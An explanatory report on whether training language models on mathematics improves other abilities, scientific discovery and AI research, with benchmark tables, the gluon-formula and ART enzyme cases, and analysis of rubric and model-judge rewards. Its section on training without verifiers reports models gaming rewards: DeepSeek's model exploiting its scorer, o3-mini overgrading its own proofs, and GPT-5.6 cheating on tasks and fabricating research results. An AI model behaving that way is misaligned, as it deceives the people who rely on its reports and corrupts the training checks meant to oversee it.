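| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
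| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two trained copies are almost equally good at AIME problems, but one programs nearly twice as well as the other and follows instructions far more reliably. This is direct evidence against using a mathematics score alone to judge general capability.

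### Recomputing the index

The RLVR copy's relative gains in mathematics were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. Its gains in other reasoning were 0.35 for science, 0.37 for programming, 0.07 for medical exams and 5.11 for planning, an average of 1.48. The second average is about 84% of the first, which gives an index of about 84, slightly above the published 79.6. Nearly all of it comes from the planning test, ACPBench.

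The base model's score of 10.7 on that test is suspiciously low. The questions are multiple choice, and with nine options or fewer, random guessing would score higher. The base model was probably not answering in a form the grading program accepted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later measured 54.3 for the same base model. Most of the apparent gain in planning therefore probably came from answering in the right format.

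| Index | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as published | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Other reasoning, recomputed | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Non-reasoning, published and recomputed | 29.3 | −41.2 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 4.6 | −37.4 |

When the index is recomputed from the paper's scores, SFT ranks slightly above RLVR on other reasoning tasks, even though the SFT copy got worse at programming and medical exams. The published figure of 68.6 for SFT matches that copy's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. Two averages in the table are also wrong. The RLVR copy's four scores on other reasoning tasks average 51.0, not 60.0, and those of a second SFT copy average 44.1, not 45.2.

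Another weakness of the index is that its formula divides by the gain in mathematics, so a very small gain can produce a very high index. That second copy, which learned from solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking turned off, raised its AIME 2024 score only from 13.0 to 16.0, but its index for other reasoning is 741.5, by far the highest of the three.

The plain scores are a better guide than the index. RLVR on mathematics raised the science score by 15 points, programming by 11 and medical exams by less than 3, and it barely changed instruction-following. Performance outside mathematics did improve, but by much less than an index of 80 suggests.

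It is less clear that the mathematics itself caused the gains in science and programming. Huan and colleagues did not train a comparison copy of the model on something else for the same length of time. Qwen models have also improved at mathematics after training with random rewards, so some of those gains in science and programming might have come from any reinforcement learning that taught the model to finish its answers properly.

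### A near-repeat in 2026

Cheng and colleagues used almost the same problems and the same Qwen base model, and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. They tested the results on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Qwen: base | Qwen: RLVR | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: start | Gemma: RLVR | Gemma: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
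| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

SFT again did damage outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14. This time, however, SFT also led to much better results in mathematics than RLVR, with a score of 63.0 on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1.

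RLVR can harm other abilities, contrary to the more hopeful finding that it improves mathematics without doing so. After RLVR, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 other tests and got worse on six, including tests of instruction-following and refusing harmful requests. Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten, but its mathematics had barely improved, so there was little gain to transfer.

One of the tool-use failures shows how a habit can hurt performance in a new setting. The task was to look up five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct tool call. The RLVR version made the same call but then asked for the tool's output, generated the rest of the exchange itself and called the tool several more times, so it failed.

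The two teams' RLVR models differ by more than 22 points on AIME 2024, although both were trained from the same base model on nearly the same problems. Differences of a few points on a single test could therefore easily come from set-up details. The gains in science and programming deserve more confidence because both teams found them in Qwen, but these gains did not clearly appear in Gemma.

### Why SFT causes more forgetting

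Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning also teaches it another model's style, which has nothing to do with mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Howard Chen and others, who identify learning from the model's own output as a major reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed the model's next-token probabilities. On instruction-following prompts, the change was 0.019 after RLVR and 0.283 after SFT on the solutions written without thinking. They also asked for a resignation email to a boss. Compared with the base model, RLVR changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response and SFT changed 158, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard proof but out of place in a short email.

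A second measurement, of the network's internal activity, is less convincing. The average shift on non-reasoning tests was 36.9 for RLVR and 38.2 for SFT with thinking. These figures are much too similar to explain why one copy scores 70.0 on IFEval and the other 42.3.

#### A model of strategies

Cheng and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. They assume that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on a mathematics problem multiplies the probability of each strategy by some factor, and a new task inherits that factor to a degree that depends on how similar the two look to the model:

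new probability ∝ old probability × (factor)^c

Here *c* is the similarity, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. When there are many training problems, each contributes one such factor.

Suppose that on a training problem RLVR doubles the probability that the model writes equations, from 40 to 80 percent, and cuts the probability that it works from an example to a third, from 60 to 20 percent. Suppose also that on a new task, the model chose each strategy half the time before the training.

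| Similarity *c* | Writes equations | Works from an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |

Training has raised the model's chance of choosing a good strategy from 50 to as much as 86 percent on a new task where only equations work, and lowered it to as little as 14 percent on one where only examples work. Transfer and forgetting can therefore have the same cause, and similarity to mathematics helps only if the new task needs the same strategies.

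In this account, RLVR strengthens every strategy that leads to right answers in training, but SFT strengthens only those the teacher used. Gemma may have lost more than Qwen because its teacher was a Qwen model, whose strategies were less like Gemma's. The account is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues use it to explain results they already had. To predict which abilities will improve, they would need to measure the similarities in a real model.

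#### Lost knowledge or lost format

Some of the forgetting is less serious than the scores suggest. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The SFT copies scored 2.3 percent in one experiment and 0.0 in the other. They must have been giving answers in a form the grader could not accept, so their scores are weak evidence about whether they could still tell true statements from false ones. Failing to answer in the requested form is still a problem for users, but it may be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

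Developers can also limit forgetting by mixing other material into mathematical training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained two copies of the model Mistral-7B on equal amounts of mathematics and general conversation. In their table of results, both still scored lower on six of eight general reasoning tests than a copy trained on conversation alone, but mostly by only one to five points.

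### The habit of thinking for longer

The solutions in that experiment were short. Zhou and colleagues got very different results from models trained on long solutions, in which the writer checks steps and tries alternatives. LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, beat the original on all six general reasoning tests. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it scored 44.5, compared with 26.4 for the original.

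LIMO can hardly have learned much new mathematics from 817 problems, and certainly not much about logic puzzles. More likely, it learned to reason at greater length. Its answers to questions from LogiQA, a test of logical reading, grew from an average of 414 tokens to 2,303.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with s1.1, a similar model trained on 1,000 problems, most of them mathematical. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions in about 420 tokens each and trained another copy on the same problems with the rewritten solutions.

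| Test | Original model | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| LogiQA | 65.4 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.3 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

The problems were the same, so the mathematics in them cannot explain the difference. GPT-4o may have changed more than the length, for example by leaving out the writer's doubts about individual steps. In either case, a way of working carried over. This supports a weak form of the training claim, that mathematics is a convenient place to learn careful reasoning. Long solutions in law or history might teach the same habit if developers had enough reliable ones.

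Longer answers do not explain all of the gains. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning improved from 79.7 to 92.2 on ARC-Challenge and from 79.8 to 91.4 on HumanEval, even though its answers on both tests became shorter. It started as a base model, so it may have learned to give its answer and stop. A version with 7 billion weights hardly improved on either test.

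These gains are also consistent with the forgetting that Huan and colleagues reported. LIMO, one of the models they audited, had an index of 16.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks. Zhou and colleagues found only the benefit because they did not test instruction following.

### Transfer into mathematics

Small experiments suggest that training on other subjects helps mathematics more than training on mathematics helps them, the opposite of what we would expect if mathematics were a special source of general reasoning. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles separately, training in any of the four improved its mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training in other domains, but logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

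*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives the more striking example of a model with 7 billion weights that was trained only on puzzles, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. On a set of very hard olympiad problems, the share it could solve in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score after RLVR from 33.1 to 46.2 by adding 5,000 programming problems to their mathematics set.

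Another team, led by Zhoujun Cheng, studied reinforcement learning across six domains in June 2025. According to their summary, transfer depended on the training domain and the difficulty of the task.

Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so almost any further training that makes them work more carefully may help them use it. That would also fit the gains from random rewards. If so, a rise in a model's mathematics score is weak evidence about what caused it or which other abilities improved. But this doesn't make mathematics worse to train on than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues also tried three popular training sets of programming, reasoning and general questions, and none produced broad improvement either.

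### Models trained on many subjects at once

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most come from the Qwen family. Companies train their largest models on far more material, from many subjects, and can add practice in any skill that starts to decline. The findings about forgetting therefore apply least to those models. If a leading model follows instructions badly after mathematical training, its developer will notice and fix the problem before release.

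Positive transfer might be stronger in larger models, but the evidence is limited. Huan and colleagues' audit includes two SFT recipes that developers applied to models of both 7 and 32 billion weights. The larger models forgot less with both recipes, but their index for other reasoning was higher with one (13.5 compared with −25.4) and lower with the other (16.0 compared with 24.5).

More training does not make transfer predictable either. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps of RLVR and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. A company that uses progress in mathematics to predict progress elsewhere may make similar errors on a larger scale.

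Epoch AI describes two possibilities for models that learn everything at once. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was high for models that were good at using computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made Claude exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and later versions of Claude are much stronger at mathematics. That improvement fits the contingent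 world if Anthropic trained specifically on mathematics, and the deep world if Claude's mathematics improved along with everything else. Outsiders do not know enough about the training to tell which happened.

Epoch AI considers developers' spending better evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised training tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if skill in mathematics carried over to those industries. Even if it did carry over, they might still invest in these tasks if direct practice gave faster results.

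A developer could test whether gains in mathematics carry over by comparing the effects of training a large model on mathematics with those of an equal amount of training on something else. Outsiders could look for an unusual task that no developer is likely to have trained for, and see whether the models that are best at mathematics also do best at it. Epoch AI suggests a test of this kind, but warns that nobody outside the companies knows which tasks are unusual for a model. If gains do not carry over, models could still become good at most intellectual work, but companies would have to pay for training in each field.

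## Whether the gains extend to open-ended science

The tool claim holds that models that are good at mathematics could speed up science even if training in mathematics improves nothing else. If they do, discoveries in fields that use mathematics should be arriving faster than before. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such a change by collecting all the public records of discoveries it could find.

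### Measured acceleration by field

METR plotted the discoveries in each field over time and looked for lines that became steeper around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might start to show. This method doesn't depend on anyone's claim that AI made a particular discovery, and it includes discoveries that people made with a model's help. But it can't separate the effects of AI from other causes of a change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

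The sharpest change was in discovering software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The last column below shows METR's counts for part of 2026, converted to a yearly rate.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
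| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

These counts probably exaggerate the practical importance of the change. Of the 15 cURL flaws with a sign of AI involvement, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. METR also quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Known vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers had exploited rose by 10 percent. However, attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

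METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but finds this harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, up from 377 in January, but these counts are only a weak guide to the papers' quality. By August, AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR's note mentions Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, but it understates mathematical progress in 2026 because the full proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came later.

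METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the work of making algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has improved by around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, and no faster recently. One of METR's seven series, the exponent for matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, whereas OpenAI's result of October lowered it by about 0.12, some 50 times as much, though so far the advance is only theoretical.

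The slow progress in optimisation is awkward for the view that AI does well wherever checking is cheap. To find out whether a new version of Stockfish is better, a computer can have it play 20,000 games against an old one. METR suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent more on AI in some fields. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
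- Some problems may be harder for language models, because of the problems themselves or because developers trained less on them.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret.
- Some fields may have better records, so that a change is easier to see.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for algorithms that make AI models cheaper to train, since those are valuable to competitors, but a poor one for Stockfish, a chess program that anyone can inspect and improve. People have tuned Stockfish for years, so there may be less left to find in it than in millions of lines of code that few people have examined for flaws.

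METR has no series for physics, chemistry or biology, because other scientists judge most work in those fields on its quality, which no single number captures. METR notes that where such a number exists, it generally comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. The acceleration is therefore easiest to measure in the fields where models have the greatest advantage. For most of science, the evidence has to come from tests and individual cases.

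### Olympiad questions and research questions

Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *FrontierScience*, compared models on two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the Olympiad set, whose questions have short answers. The answer to one is a single formula for where a small mass would stay at rest relative to two heavier bodies that circle each other. Working scientists wrote the Research set, using problems like those they meet in their own projects. Each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours.

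A Research answer is an essay or a derivation, so the scientists wrote a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question. Each rubric is worth ten points, and an answer needs seven to pass. One chemistry question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a family of dyes affects their structure, colour and reactivity. An answer earns one point for correctly explaining why the traditional way of making the dyes gives chemists little control over those atoms, or half a point for mentioning the limitations only in general terms. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers.

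GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on the Olympiad set, close to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76 percent, but 25 percent on the Research set. Letting GPT-5.2 think for longer had raised its scores from 67.5 and 18 percent, but did not close the gap between the two sets.

Part of the gap comes from the passing mark. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. A model that meets 55 percent of the criteria on average would pass 27 percent of the questions, and one that meets 75 percent would pass 78 percent. A moderate difference in the quality of answers can therefore produce a large difference in pass rates. Wang and colleagues also removed or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which lowers all the scores. They did not test any people, so nobody knows how a physicist from another speciality would have done.

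Scores on the Research set have risen since then. Lushbinary, a technology blog, lists results that Meta published in April 2026: 38.3 percent for its own Muse Spark, 36.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 23.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in a mode that uses extra computation. On the 60 public questions, those scores equal 23, 22 and 14 passes, so the top two models are one question apart. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the company used the higher of each rival's own published score and Meta's measurement, so it is less likely to have understated its competitors.

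The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, allow a comparison between mathematics and several scientific tests, though not FrontierScience. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the previous model's score and 100 percent the new model closed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
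| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Astra nearly mastered the hardest mathematics test but was barely better than its predecessor at questions about the life sciences. This is evidence against a single ability that improves in every field at once, though Astra's large gain on Terminal-Bench Science complicates that conclusion. Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the science version presumably uses scientific tasks. Astra therefore improved at some scientific work outside pure mathematics, apparently where it could run programs and see the results. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and faulty questions might also be lowering the life-science scores, as they did on FrontierMath before Epoch AI corrected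 it.

Models also have trouble working out what a body of medical evidence shows. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares their conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question and judge what they show together. The best model in the September 2026 update was GPT-6.1 Sol. About 44 percent of its factual claims agreed with the reviews, and it covered about 45 percent of the reviews' findings. Its combined score was 0.411, up from a best of 0.337 when the benchmark first appeared. This work requires deciding which studies to trust and whether they measured the same thing, so a model can do all the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

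Frontier models that reason well about science do not reliably predict what it will find, according to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). This matters for research because choosing an experiment involves predicting how it will turn out.

### A formula for gluons

Theoretical physics is the natural place for a model that is good at mathematics to help. The best-documented case there dates from February 2026 and concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate a quantity called an amplitude to find the probability that particles will interact in a certain way. A gluon's spin can take two directions, called positive and negative helicity. Standard arguments suggest that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity and all the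 others have positive helicity.

Three physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, thought otherwise, because the standard arguments assume that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment, and they fail for one precisely defined alignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions were enormous, since their complexity grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. Neither the group nor an earlier version of ChatGPT could simplify them. The chatbot "just fumbled," Strominger said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

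GPT-5.2 Pro did simplify them, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A much simpler example of this kind of step uses the sums 1, 1+3 and 1+3+5, which equal 1, 4 and 9. They suggest that the first *n* odd numbers add up to n², but three cases don't prove it. An internal OpenAI model then worked on the gluon problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They also confirmed that the formula is consistent with a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones, and that it behaves correctly when one gluon has very little energy.

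The physicists suspected that the textbooks were incomplete, identified the conditions under which the exception occurs, and did the hand calculations for up to six gluons. The models then found the general formula and its proof, which the physicists had failed to find. Strominger had deliberately chosen a problem that he could state clearly but his group had been unable to solve. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study who was not one of the paper's authors, said he had long felt that computers might one day automate the search for simple formulas, and that this case seemed especially well suited to AI.

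This is good evidence for the tool claim in a science whose theory is already mathematical. The physicists already accepted the theory of gluons, so the answer followed from it by calculation, without a particle accelerator. How much time the models saved is less clear, because Strominger thought his group might have found a trick the next day or might never have solved the problem. The result was not a one-off, however. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how the group used GPT-5.2 Pro to find similar results for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

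Alex Lupsasca, who set up the collaboration, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. He had recently joined OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge. His own view of AI began to change when ChatGPT took 11 minutes to solve an equation he had been stuck on, for the magnetic fields around pulsars. It used an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though it made a slip in the final answer. Recall of that kind may be as useful to a working scientist as original reasoning.

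### The disputed enzyme system

Mathematics contributed much less to Anthropic's biology result of September 2026. That spring, the company had formed a group to search DNA data for unknown families of proteins. Several tools of modern biology began with odd molecules in microbes. One is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing method. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found another candidate for such a tool with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

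About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein nobody had identified. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named the system ART.

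The company said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, while the agents spent almost 20,000 hours in total. Claude was fast because many copies worked at once, not because each copy was quicker than a biologist. Using many copies is still useful if they are cheap enough.

People did all the laboratory work after the search. Their first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable to act on chosen targets, as CRISPR is, but its function is unknown. The work had not been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released, and said they deserved further study.

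Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had found the system independently. He said his group had studied the enzymes for four years and had shared its work with Claude, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to a summary in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first noticed the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and feared that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

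Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished, and outsiders cannot check the other two, which contradict it. Mestre also said his group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Claude was supposed to have found for itself. The overlap could therefore be innocent, since two careful searches of the same data could easily turn up the same repeats.

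Anthropic could test the suspicion by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. The test would be informative if the older model also found ART, but a failure might only mean that older models are weaker.

Even on Anthropic's account, ART is only a promising lead, and its value depends on experiments people have yet to do. It is also only indirect evidence about mathematics, because Claude had to recognise an unusual pattern in DNA and judge that it was worth pursuing, which is closer to choosing a question than to proving a theorem. If the agents did that independently, this is a small piece of evidence against the view that models can only answer questions people pose.

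### Training where no verifier exists

To make models better at this kind of work, developers need a substitute for the answer key, such as a rubric. Wang and colleagues used their rubrics only for testing, but a developer could have a model write several answers to a question and reward each according to the rubric points it earns.

Grading answers with points instead of pass or fail lets a model improve on a question it has never answered well enough to pass. Suppose it writes four answers worth 2, 4, 4 and 6 points, and a pass requires seven. Under pass-or-fail grading, all four get the same reward, so GRPO, the training method that compares a model's attempts with one another, produces no training signal. With the points as rewards, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41.

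The writer of a rubric must know in advance what a good answer contains. Some criteria in *FrontierScience*, for example, require a particular equation. A model that solved the problem by a new method that didn't use the equation would lose those points, and training on such a rubric would discourage the new method. In research, the unexpected answer may be the most valuable. Rubrics are therefore better suited to teaching what experts already know how to do.

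People are too slow to grade millions of answers against a rubric, so developers use another model as the judge. Wang and colleagues report that model and human judges did not differ meaningfully when both followed the rubric. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, ten human evaluators and a model applied the same rules for removing bad questions from the benchmark, and the model was stricter on average. But a judge that agrees with people on ordinary material may not remain reliable in training, when the model it grades is changing in whatever way earns more reward.

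A judge that makes few mistakes can still give a lot of misleading rewards on hard problems. Suppose that it accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If a share *p* of the model's attempts are right, then the share of rewards that go to right answers is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With *f* at 5 percent, the results are:

| Attempts that are right | Rewards that go to right answers |
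|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

On the hardest problems, most of the rewards would go to wrong answers that the judge accepted. Training would make such answers more common, which would raise the judge's error rate. DeepSeek's model, for example, began to exploit the neural scorer that graded its writing. A judge's error rate can also be far higher than 5 percent. In the 2025 olympiad experiment, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 20 times as many points as the human graders did.

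It is easier to fool a judge with a scientific report than with a proof, because the report describes work the judge did not see. A reader can find a false step in a proof on the page, but may have no way to tell that a measurement in a report was invented. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A judge that sees only the final write-up could reward that behaviour. To detect it, the judge would need the data and programs behind the results, and enough time to rerun the programs.

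The most direct substitute for a verifier is an experiment. A model could propose a molecule, a robot could make and test it, and the measurement could serve as the reward. Good writing wouldn't affect that reward, and an unexpected solution would score as well as a familiar one. At Anthropic, a single team trains Claude in biology and runs experiments, and The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help. The search that found ART used existing data, so it didn't test whether a model can learn from experiments in this way.

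Such training would be slow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million graded solutions. A laboratory with 1,000 robotic stations working continuously would need about seven months to run that many tests if each took an hour, and about a century if each took a week, as experiments on living cells can. A model that starts with a good knowledge of chemistry would presumably need far fewer tests, but nobody has established how many.

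Experiments also give wrong results. If a chemical test wrongly reports success for 10 percent of useless molecules and only one molecule in 100 works, about nine in ten of the model's rewards will be for useless molecules, even if the test never misses a good one. The laboratory can retest each apparent success, which takes more time, but retesting does not help when the test measures the wrong thing. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing in a patient, and a model trained on dish results will get better at finding drugs that work in a dish, whether or not they help patients.

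### Ideas, checking and the time that experiments take

Research can be slow because nobody has the right idea, because checking an idea takes a lot of expert work, or because an experiment takes a long time to run. Better mathematical reasoning affects each of these obstacles differently.

The gluon physicists lacked an idea, the formula, which the models supplied. Checking then became the slowest part. The internal model took 12 hours to produce the proof, and the physicists took a week to check it and write the paper. Working continuously at that rate, a model would produce 14 such results a week, and the group could handle only one. Automatic proof checking would help where the theory can be expressed in Lean, and physicists can often check results with further calculations. A team deciding whether to trust a set of medical studies has no comparable way to speed up its checks.

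For ART, there are already more ideas than experiments to test them. Claude's agents picked out 20 leads in less than a day, but biologists may study one of them for months and still not know what it does. Finding 2,000 leads would not help biologists much unless the agents could also identify which were most likely to matter.

Drug trials show most clearly what happens when waiting is the obstacle. Imagine a trial of a drug for a slowly progressing disease, in which patients need three years of treatment before doctors can see whether it works. Now suppose that AI makes all the planning and analysis ten times faster:

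| Stage | Without AI | With reasoning ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the trial | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Recruiting patients | 12 months | 12 months |
| Treating and observing them | 36 months | 36 months |
| Analysing the results | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Total | 54 months | 48.6 months |

The trial is only 10 percent shorter. Even if the reasoning took no time at all, the trial would last 48 months. The general formula, for a project in which a share *f* of the time goes on reasoning and AI speeds up reasoning by a factor of *s*, is

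new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

In this example *f* is one ninth, so no value of *s* can save more than one ninth of the time.

AI could save more time by improving ideas for drugs than by producing them faster. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. If AI helped to design a drug with twice the effect, the trial would need about a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them might take three months instead of 12. AI might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts how a patient will be doing three years later. Doctors could trust that sign only after long trials had confirmed its predictions, so the first drugs to use it would still have to wait.

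The largest saving might come from running fewer trials. If one drug in ten succeeds, a company needs ten trials on average for each success. If a model's advice raised the rate to one in five, the company would need only five, though each would last as long as before. If it tests drugs one after another, its average wait for a success would halve. If it can afford to test all ten at once, it would save money but hardly any time.

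## Whether mathematical ability speeds up AI research

If models that are good at mathematics can speed up any science, AI research is a likely candidate, because researchers can often test an idea on a computer in hours or days, much faster than a doctor can run a drug trial. The stakes are also highest in AI research, because speeding it up could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each better model helps build the next.

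The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but disagree, arguing that improvements may become harder to find or that the machines may depend on something they cannot speed up.

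### How much AI research resembles mathematics

Some AI research has a verifier almost as good as an answer key. A program can time two versions of a piece of code, or compare how well two small models predict text after the same amount of training. AI agents do well at such tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one on training models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

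Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is work like this and comes down to software engineering. If so, automating that work needs no great scientific insight. But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently, where checking results takes few resources, than with designing new architectures (the basic layouts of networks), where it takes many.

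Mathematical ability is only one of the skills used in AI research. An agent that makes code faster mostly writes programs and measures how fast they run. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is purely mathematical, but it has not yet made any model cheaper to train. Nearly all the evidence on AI research concerns agents that can do mathematics, write programs and use tools, and nobody has measured how much of their usefulness comes from their mathematical ability.

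### A calculation with Amdahl's law

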